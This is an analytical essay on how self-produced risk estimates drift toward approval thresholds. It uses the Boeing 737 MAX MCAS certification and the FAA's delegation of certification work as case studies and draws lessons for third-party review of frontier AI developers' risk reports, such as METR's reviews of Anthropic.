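# AI developers' own risk estimates and the lessons of delegated aviation certification

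## Risk estimates made by the party that needs approval

A risk estimate is a stated probability, frequency or verbal level (such as "very low") for a defined harm. Regulators and companies use risk estimates to decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers or a reactor may run, and lately whether an AI model may go on sale. The decision usually depends on whether the estimate is below a set value, called the acceptance threshold. In many technical industries, the company that wants the approval also produces the estimate, because its engineers designed the system, hold the test data and know how the parts tend to fail. A regulator would need nearly a second engineering department to work out every figure itself.

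The company with the knowledge also has the most to gain from approval. If its estimate is slightly above the threshold instead of slightly below, it may have to redesign the product, delay it or abandon it. Some companies may cheat, but an estimate can also drift toward the acceptable value without anyone lying, through choices that each look defensible. Drift is harder to police than fraud because an investigator who reviews the file afterwards may find no single step to object to.

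Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are in this position. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models and use safety frameworks they wrote themselves to judge whether the dangers are low enough for release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries. Aviation is a good first example because its risk figures are unusually explicit.

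### The aviation severity scale

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. The manufacturer and its suppliers assess the design's safety, and the FAA reviews and accepts their assessment, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Engineers first list the ways the aircraft's functions can fail. They then give each failure condition a hazard classification, a severity grade that determines how rare the condition must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that gives official guidance on one acceptable way to meet a rule, lists the current figures as average probabilities per flight hour. Each figure means "on the order of" the value shown.

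| Grade | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Usual depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | Appraisal of the design and installation |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | Often similarity to earlier systems and their service history, or a qualitative assessment |
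| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | Detailed safety analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | Detailed safety analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. No test programme can confirm such a low figure, so everyone has to rely on the analysis until the fleet has flown for a long time. The FAA generally considers a purely quantitative argument insufficient for a catastrophic condition, and the ban on single failures holds whatever probability the manufacturer calculates. But both protections apply only once someone has classified the condition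 as catastrophic.

The analysis the FAA expects, shown in the last column of the table, matters as much as the permitted probability in the third. For a major condition, a manufacturer can usually satisfy the FAA by showing that the system resembles ones already in service with a good record. For a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA expects a detailed analysis, except for simple, conventional installations and systems very close to proven ones. A lower grade therefore raises the permitted probability and also removes the analysis most likely to reveal that the grade was too low.

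The manufacturer makes the first choice of grade. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the edition Boeing followed for the 737 MAX, the applicant was responsible for identifying and classifying each failure condition and was then supposed to get early agreement from the FAA's certification office. That edition had only three grades, and "major" covered everything from a significant loss of safety margin to a crew unable to do its job reliably. Boeing gave a grade of "major" to the unintended activation of MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from one sensor.

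### Five ways an estimate drifts

An estimate can drift as the people making it define the hazard, choose the inputs, set the scope of the analysis, decide when to stop revising, and set the threshold.

Defining the hazard is the first step in a risk estimate, and it can affect the result more than all the later steps. Moving a failure from "catastrophic" to "major" multiplies its permitted probability by 10,000. Analysts assign the grade by judgment, since classification is, in the FAA's words, "necessarily qualitative". They may choose a milder grade because the crew could notice and correct the failure, so an optimistic view of pilots can lower the grade before any calculation. Something similar can happen with AI. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, and that the risk of catastrophe by that route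 was therefore very low. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, objected to the definition. It argued that AI could speed up AI research dramatically while humans still set its direction, and that much the same dangers would follow.

METR found mild bias in the choice of inputs in the same document. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 45 per cent would have given the same answer. Anthropic went back to the five respondents who at first answered differently, and later explained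 that they had had a different threshold in mind or had changed their views on reflection. Because Anthropic rechecked no other answers, this could only move the result towards "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five hard, and it agreed that the risk was very low, though it relied on evidence from outside the report to reach that view.

The scope of an analysis affects the risk estimate less visibly, because a cause left out adds nothing to the total. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. Instead, it asks manufacturers to verify, with specialists and sometimes in a simulator, that a crew will recognise a warning and can act on it in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may treat the corrective action as done, which sets the probability of crew failure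 to zero. As the NTSB pointed out, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a given design. The analysis can also miss combinations of failures. Two conditions that are each minor or major may be catastrophic together, and an analyst who examines one system at a time will not see this.

A risk estimate also depends on when the analysts stop revising it. The FAA wants the hazard assessment early in a project, with updates as the design develops. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft that is already certified, it must at least consider the effect on the existing safety assessment, but it may simply state that the old assessment still applies. This is sensible for one small change, but after many, the assessment can describe an aircraft that is no longer built. AI models change faster, and Brundage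 and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Analysts also have a strong incentive to search their inputs for excess caution when their figure fails the threshold, but once it passes, the delivery date gives them a reason to stop checking.

The threshold also depends on judgement. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the British regulators of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, they assumed that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁷ / 100 =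 10⁻⁹. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test but have three times the intended total risk. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed under the whole system of rules have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better argument than the original arithmetic. An AI developer that writes its own threshold can change it, which an aircraft manufacturer cannot do.

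### A worked example

A made-up case shows how little each choice has to contribute. Suppose a company must show that a storage tank has a yearly probability of releasing toxic gas below 10⁻⁶. A release requires a valve fault, an alarm that misses the fault and a backup valve that fails to close. The company's best estimates are 0.1 valve faults a year, a 0.01 chance that the alarm misses one, and a 0.01 chance that the backup then fails. The central estimate is

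0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year,

ten times too high.

Each input, however, is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. For every one of them the engineers can point to respectable data at the favourable end of the range, a third of the central value. Taking the favourable end each time divides the product by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:

10⁻⁵ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

The tank passes by a wide margin, and no statement in the file is false. The unfavourable ends of the ranges would have given 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the same evidence supports estimates that differ by a factor of 729.

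The problem is that all three choices lower the estimate. If the three uncertainties are independent, each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), and a factor of 3 either way covers the true value nine times in ten, then the probability that the true risk is below 10⁻⁶ is only about 2 per cent. The probability that it is as low as the reported figure is about 0.2 per cent. With five inputs, the same approach could lower the estimate by a factor of 243, and real analyses can have many more inputs.

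The FAA has a remedy for this on paper. If a manufacturer cannot validate data that decide whether a failure condition is acceptable, it should add conservatism or show that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertainty. The tank would fail that test, because returning any one input to its central value raises the result to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA also accepts a calculated figure up to three times the limit as "on the order of" the limit, because the underlying data are imprecise. With the same tolerance, two favourable inputs would be enough for the tank to pass.

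### Who checks the estimate

An outsider can test a company's risk estimate in two ways. In an external review, the outsider checks the company's argument for weak steps and judges whether the conclusion follows. In an independent assessment, the outsider gathers evidence and makes its own estimate. METR published one of each about Anthropic on the same day in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own view of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

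The difference between a reviewer and an assessor matters for drift because an assessor can choose the question, while a reviewer usually has to start from the company's question and the evidence the company thought relevant, even if the reviewer can object to a hazard definition or a missing cause. Both depend on the company for any information that isn't public, so neither label alone shows how independent a check is. Checks can be compared more fairly across industries by looking at who selects the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, whether the findings are made public, and who can stop the product's release.

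A company that can choose its checkers can pick a lenient one, and checkers who know this have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors can depend on companies for more than payment. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments but accepts model access and usage credits from developers. It also needs the companies to keep inviting it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it contested.

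A checker's access limits which kinds of drift the checker can find. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Reviewers who have only a report can test its reasoning but are unlikely to discover evidence that the company left out. For the four-developer assessment, by contrast, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text.

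Others can act on a checker's findings only if those findings are published. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The four developers in the earlier exercise could not block the report, but each could have withdrawn beforehand without public notice. Such rights matter even when unused, because readers cannot know how many reviews went unpublished.

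Aviation and AI differ most in whether an outside body can stop a release. The FAA can deny a manufacturer a certificate by withholding its finding that the design complies with the rules. METR can publish criticism, sometimes only with the company's consent. It sent Anthropic the final versions of its review of the February report on 27 April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months.

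## Boeing's and the FAA's risk estimates for the 737 MAX software

Before the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing concluded that an unwanted activation of the MCAS software would be a "major" failure that pilots could handle. In December 2018, five weeks after a MAX had crashed in Indonesia, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. The aircraft stayed in service, and another one crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

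### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a late version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Because the 737 sits low, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the new engines tended to push the nose higher when it was already high, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The report also describes a test manoeuvre in which the control column slackened as the pilot pulled, although the FAA's rules require a smooth increase in force. According to the report, Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them inadequate, and turned to software.

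The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle sets the aircraft's balance between nose-up and nose-down (its trim). It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which the MAX measures with one sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS could act only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. From the NTSB's description, the sequence was this:

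1. The flight computer compared the reading from one sensor with a threshold that varied with speed.
2. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

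MCAS used one sensor per flight, alternating between left and right, and never compared the two. If the sensor in use stuck at a high reading, step 3 never happened and step 4 could repeat for as long as the pilots kept flying by hand with the flaps up. An earlier MCAS that Boeing built for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker, had more protection. It took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and had little power to lower the nose. A pilot could also cancel it by pulling back on the column.

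### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and did not stop. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then raised them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

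On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault and landed safely. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019 the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight recorder indicates they used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the switches were on again. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the nose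 dropped. All 157 people on board died.

### Why Boeing graded the failure "major"

Boeing graded MCAS failures by severity in its functional hazard assessment. For the normal flight envelope, the conditions of ordinary flight, it listed two hazards from "uncommanded MCAS" and graded both "major", two grades below "catastrophic". In one of them, the hazard relevant to the two crashes, MCAS would move the stabiliser to the limit of its authority.

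Boeing explained the grade to the NTSB in 2019. Pilots would notice the movement, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the flight path would change or the column would grow heavy. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure that every 737 pilot learns to handle, and would follow the procedure for it, which includes the cutout switches. Behind this lay four assumptions about pilots:

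- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew carries out the memorised procedures that it learned in training.

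Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they matched the FAA's rules and guidance. The FAA's flight-test guide told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would relieve heavy control forces at once. Other FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities that examined the certification in 2019, looked for the research behind the FAA's assumed reaction times and found none.

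Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose go down. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate the causes of the movement because it wanted to measure the response whatever the cause. The pilots therefore had a single symptom to interpret, and it pointed to the right procedure. This removed most of the difficulty, because a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker and makes the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, with an alert for each. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to interpret all of this before MCAS moved the stabiliser. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight said that his crew had worked through three checklists, including the runaway stabiliser procedure.

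The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew's response. It was also concerned about other aircraft, because the FAA let every manufacturer make the same assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

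The "major" grade also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the sensor. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, engineers normally build a fault tree, which works back from the failure to every combination of events that could cause it. They may also do a failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each component's failure to its consequences. A "major" grade required neither. Either method would have linked the false activation to the single sensor and raised the question of how often that sensor fails. Data on such failures existed, and the House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

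On 17 December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing said it had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had left it out of its analysis of single and multiple failures, "per Engineering judgment". This was the failure that caused both crashes. Boeing had also considered the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, and had judged that combination extremely improbable, and therefore acceptable, without trying it in the simulator.

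### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and for manoeuvres that airline pilots seldom fly. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the angle of attack and the g-force both exceeded set thresholds. Early in 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign. It allowed MCAS to act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, just over four times the earlier limit.

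Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the danger after this change. When committee staff questioned the FAA's head of aviation safety in 2019, they referred to the "absence of a risk assessment" for the redesign. The NTSB reported that Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator and found no reason to change the grade. Boeing's December 2018 presentation largely settles the matter, showing that Boeing had repeated the pilots' evaluation but had not repeated the failure analysis or corrected the documents that described the system.

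| Item | What Boeing did after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Hazard grade | Re-evaluated it with pilots in a simulator and kept "major", according to the NTSB |
| Description of the failure in the hazard table | Left the earlier, preliminary limits on MCAS's authority in place |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Had finished it before the redesign and did not redo it |
| Certification plans and preliminary system safety assessment | Did not add the extension to low speed, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review found |
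| Internal requirements sheet for MCAS | Issued a new version with the 2.5-degree limit; has found no record of sending it to the FAA |
| Pilots' operations manual | Asked the FAA on the same day for permission to remove MCAS, and got it |

The FAA had some knowledge of the change. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now covered low speeds. Boeing also said that FAA staff had watched the new version operate during certification flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA had known something of MCAS. But the information had reached unconnected groups in fragments, and the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. FAA staff who relied on these documents had a description of the old version, and they included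 the official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. About three hours after the redesign was approved, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote to assure this official that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of the redesign.

Boeing also had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 an employee warned in a meeting summary that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to use the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing answers that it repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and airlines and called it new, which is true of some of its communications.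 But the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, the FAA's formal treatment of a certification question. It thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column. None of the MAX programme's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

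Boeing's engineers asked more than once how a sensor failure would affect MCAS. In December 2015 one of them, who was also authorised to act for the FAA, asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing the pilot's own trim, and an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague thought the repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim over time, which is what happened in the Lion Air crash.

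Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 decided that other systems would react to a faulty sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small by comparison, and that they had "no need to redesign". Boeing's experts judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. They recorded their reasoning in an email and not in the certification files, so a later reviewer of those files could not have challenged it. After the crash, Indonesia's accident investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator and found that two activations with no response from the pilot made the control column too heavy to move.

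Boeing concluded in December 2018 that none of these omissions broke a rule. The FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS in early 2019 and also found no "noncompliances", in a draft it never finalised. But its reviewers found that an independent reader could not have assessed the system from Boeing's safety assessment alone.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence from 2012 that some pilots would respond too slowly. In a simulator that autumn, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot pulls the aircraft to a high angle of attack at speed. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and rated the result "catastrophic". On 1 November 2012 an engineer asked the test pilots whether "hazardous"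 was the right rating because trained crews would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should design for "catastrophic" because some would not.

Boeing adopted the milder rating. Between 2015 and 2018 it issued six versions of an internal requirements sheet for MCAS, and the passage on this failure stayed almost the same in each, even after the 2016 redesign. The sheets rated the failure "hazardous" given training and teamwork, and put a typical reaction time at about four seconds. If the pilot took more than ten seconds to react, they rated it catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. At least four Boeing employees who were authorised to make findings for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets. Neither the House committee nor Boeing has found a record that anyone told the FAA about the ten-second result. Teal, the chief project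 engineer, told the committee that he learned of it only in 2020. He had also approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The test involved two people, too few to show that half of all pilots would have failed. It also took place in a steep turn, outside the conditions to which the "major" grade applied, so the "hazardous" finding does not contradict that grade. Teal said that he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene, and the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, gave Congress a similar answer. But if the outcome depends on how quickly pilots react, the proportion of slow pilots determines the risk, and a professional test pilot had just been one of them. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in its files but based the grade on the typical one. It could have estimated the proportion of slow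 pilots by testing more pilots in the simulator, including ordinary airline pilots.

Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, so they could not prepare for it. Asked why, Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, said in written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives that training equips pilots to address the condition in front of them without diagnosing its underlying cause. This works when the symptoms indicate a single condition, but on the accident flights they indicated several.

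### The FAA's calculation after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to operators of the MAX. In it, the FAA described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight, but did not mention MCAS. The FAA then estimated the remaining risk with the directive in force, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a method for calculating the risk from a defect found in aircraft already in service. An analyst sets out the chain of events leading from the defect to an accident, assigns a probability to each link, and multiplies these by the amount of flying the fleet will do.

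The FAA's analysts completed the calculation on 3 December 2018. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years, and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake, while the other would crash. They also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. They estimated more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over those 30 years, or about one crash every two years with about 193 deaths in each.

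The crew assumption enters the calculation as a simple multiplier:

expected crashes = false activations × share of crews that fail.

If 1 in 100 false activations ends in a crash, 15 crashes would require 1,500 false activations over 30 years. That is 50 a year across the fleet, or about one for every three aircraft over their lifetimes.

A rough conversion to flight hours allows a comparison with the FAA's severity scale. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 4,800 × 30 × 3,000 = 432 million hours over 30 years. The rate of false activations is then 1,500 / 432 million, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the 10⁻⁵ that the FAA permits for a "major" failure. If 99 per cent of crews coped, the rate of crashes would be a hundredth of that, 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 35 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. The sensor could therefore meet the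 limit for a major failure, which is how Boeing had classified this one, even though the failure should have been classified as catastrophic and exceeded that limit.

Boeing reached a similar view after the crash. Its safety review board judged that the probability of losing an aircraft because the crew responded inappropriately to a sensor error was greater than 10⁻⁹ per flight, according to papers printed with the record of a December 2019 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). This decision replaced an earlier one that had put the problem in a lesser category, "other".

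### Why the fleet kept flying

The FAA's best argument for keeping the MAX in service was that the estimate of 15 crashes assumed the software would never be fixed. Dickson told Congress in writing that the agency had already decided to require a design change when it issued its directive. The FAA expected Boeing to have corrected software ready by July 2019, so the fleet would be exposed for months rather than 30 years.

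The FAA's lifetime figure of 15 crashes, spread over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each (144,000 aircraft-years), is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet grew to 387 aircraft by March 2019. If an average of 350 flew for the seven months from December to July, they would accumulate about 204 aircraft-years, for an expected 0.02 crashes, or about a 1 in 50 chance of a crash. The chance would be somewhat higher if many of the 4,800 aircraft flew for less than the full 30 years. The next table repeats the calculation with two other values for the crews, chosen only for illustration.

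| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over 30 years | Expected crashes, December 2018 to July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1 |

A 1 in 50 chance of losing an airliner full of people was small enough that a regulator could prefer a quick software fix to grounding the fleet, though whether it was tolerable is open to argument. That estimate depended on the assumption that only 1 in 100 crews would fail. If half of all crews would fail, the same reasoning predicts about one crash before the fix.

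The evidence for that figure was poor. By December 2018, investigators knew of two flights on which a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, one of which had crashed. Two flights cannot establish a rate, and both took place before the directive, which may have made later crews more likely to cope. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after the directive, apparently followed its instruction to use the cutout switches, but by then they could barely hold the aircraft level. Their flight shows that dividing crews into those that respond correctly and those that do not is too crude. The House committee called the assumption a gross overestimate of pilots' reliability and cited a Boeing test pilot who had been slow to respond. The FAA's analysts had apparently never heard about that pilot.

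FAA officials gave other, weaker reasons. Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause of the first crash, but later said in written answers that the FAA had known, after the accident, that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said the flight deck's design relied on pilots to intervene: "Pilots are part of the system". Bahrami believed the staff had used TARAM correctly but was not familiar with the details of the result. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the calculation on 11 December 2018. The FAA has declined to tell the committee who else knew of it. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software.

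Boeing needed the certificate, and its "major" grade made approval cheaper and quicker. The FAA had no commercial stake in the aircraft, did the calculation itself, and produced a number that embarrassed everyone involved. Yet its analysts shared Boeing's view of pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots were certain to respond correctly and the FAA assumed that they were 99 per cent certain to, but neither had tested this on ordinary crews with the stick shaker going and the instruments disagreeing. The FAA's independence from Boeing did not correct this belief, which the FAA had written into its own guidance.

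### The National Academies' review

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found the same weakness in the method as a whole in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). Their committee supported calculating risk systematically for aircraft in service and treated TARAM as a first attempt to do so. But it found "no apparent mechanism" in TARAM for assessing how reliably pilots, cabin crews and mechanics perform in the situations they actually face, so analysts had no tested way to obtain a probability for the crew. The committee recommended that the FAA work with manufacturers and airlines to measure human performance across the range of conditions in civil aviation, and keep the data up to date.

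TARAM also included no guidance on uncertainty. Analysts could choose to vary one input at a time to see how the result changed, but they weren't told how wide a range to try. The committee warned that when inputs were based on little data or on engineering judgement, the result could be uncertain enough to mislead decision-makers. The crew assumption for the MAX is a good example. "Somewhere between 15 and several hundred crashes, depending on a number we have not measured" would have been a fairer summary than the precise-sounding "about 15 crashes", and harder to set aside while waiting for a software update.

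The committee also found that by 2022 the FAA had only one recognised expert on TARAM. The agency depended on manufacturers and airlines for data but had no agreements requiring them to supply it in time. It made little use of the safety assessments from certification when it analysed the same aircraft in service, although comparing the two could show where an early assumption had failed. The committee thought it critical that the administrator and senior staff know and understand the result when a defect could have serious consequences. It asked the FAA to study, within a year, whether independent peer review would be workable for both the risk figures and the decisions based on them, but it did not demand such review.

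## How the FAA delegated certification to Boeing, and what changed

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees as well as its data. It authorised some of them to act on its behalf, and they made many of the findings it needed to certify the 737 MAX. This practice of letting a company's own staff make findings for the regulator is called delegation. Boeing's staff do this work under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an FAA programme that lets a company do certification work for the agency.

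### From individual designees to a company unit

Congress first allowed aviation regulators to delegate work in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), an expert panel's review of Boeing's ODA. Before the ODA programme, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and others working as independent consultants. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, each engineer dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. An engineer employed by Boeing had a conflict of interest even then, but the FAA had chosen the engineer and the engineer could talk directly with the FAA contact.

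The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005 and finished introducing it in 2009, the year Boeing received its authorisation. From then on, Boeing appointed the members of its ODA unit with little FAA involvement. By 2019 the unit had about 1,500 members, who approved designs, witnessed tests and inspected parts. The FAA's rules treated them as legally distinct from Boeing while they did this work and required them to act independently of it, but Boeing still paid and supervised them.

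The ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between these engineers and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists received. Under the procedure described in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an engineer with a question first had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit. Engineers could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and they then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer who doubted a hazard grade therefore had no easy way to tell the FAA privately.

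### Which findings the FAA kept

The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. On the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 per cent) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. The final share was not unusual. Inspector general figures cited by the House committee show that four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

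Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than how large a share it delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept safety-critical items, including the system safety documents related to the MCAS software, but later delegated them to Boeing. The FAA also let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans at the outset, and more as the project went on. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules, so whoever accepts them helps decide what evidence will be examined. The reviewers did not examine every other company's ODA, but they did not think the FAA commonly delegated the acceptance of these plans.

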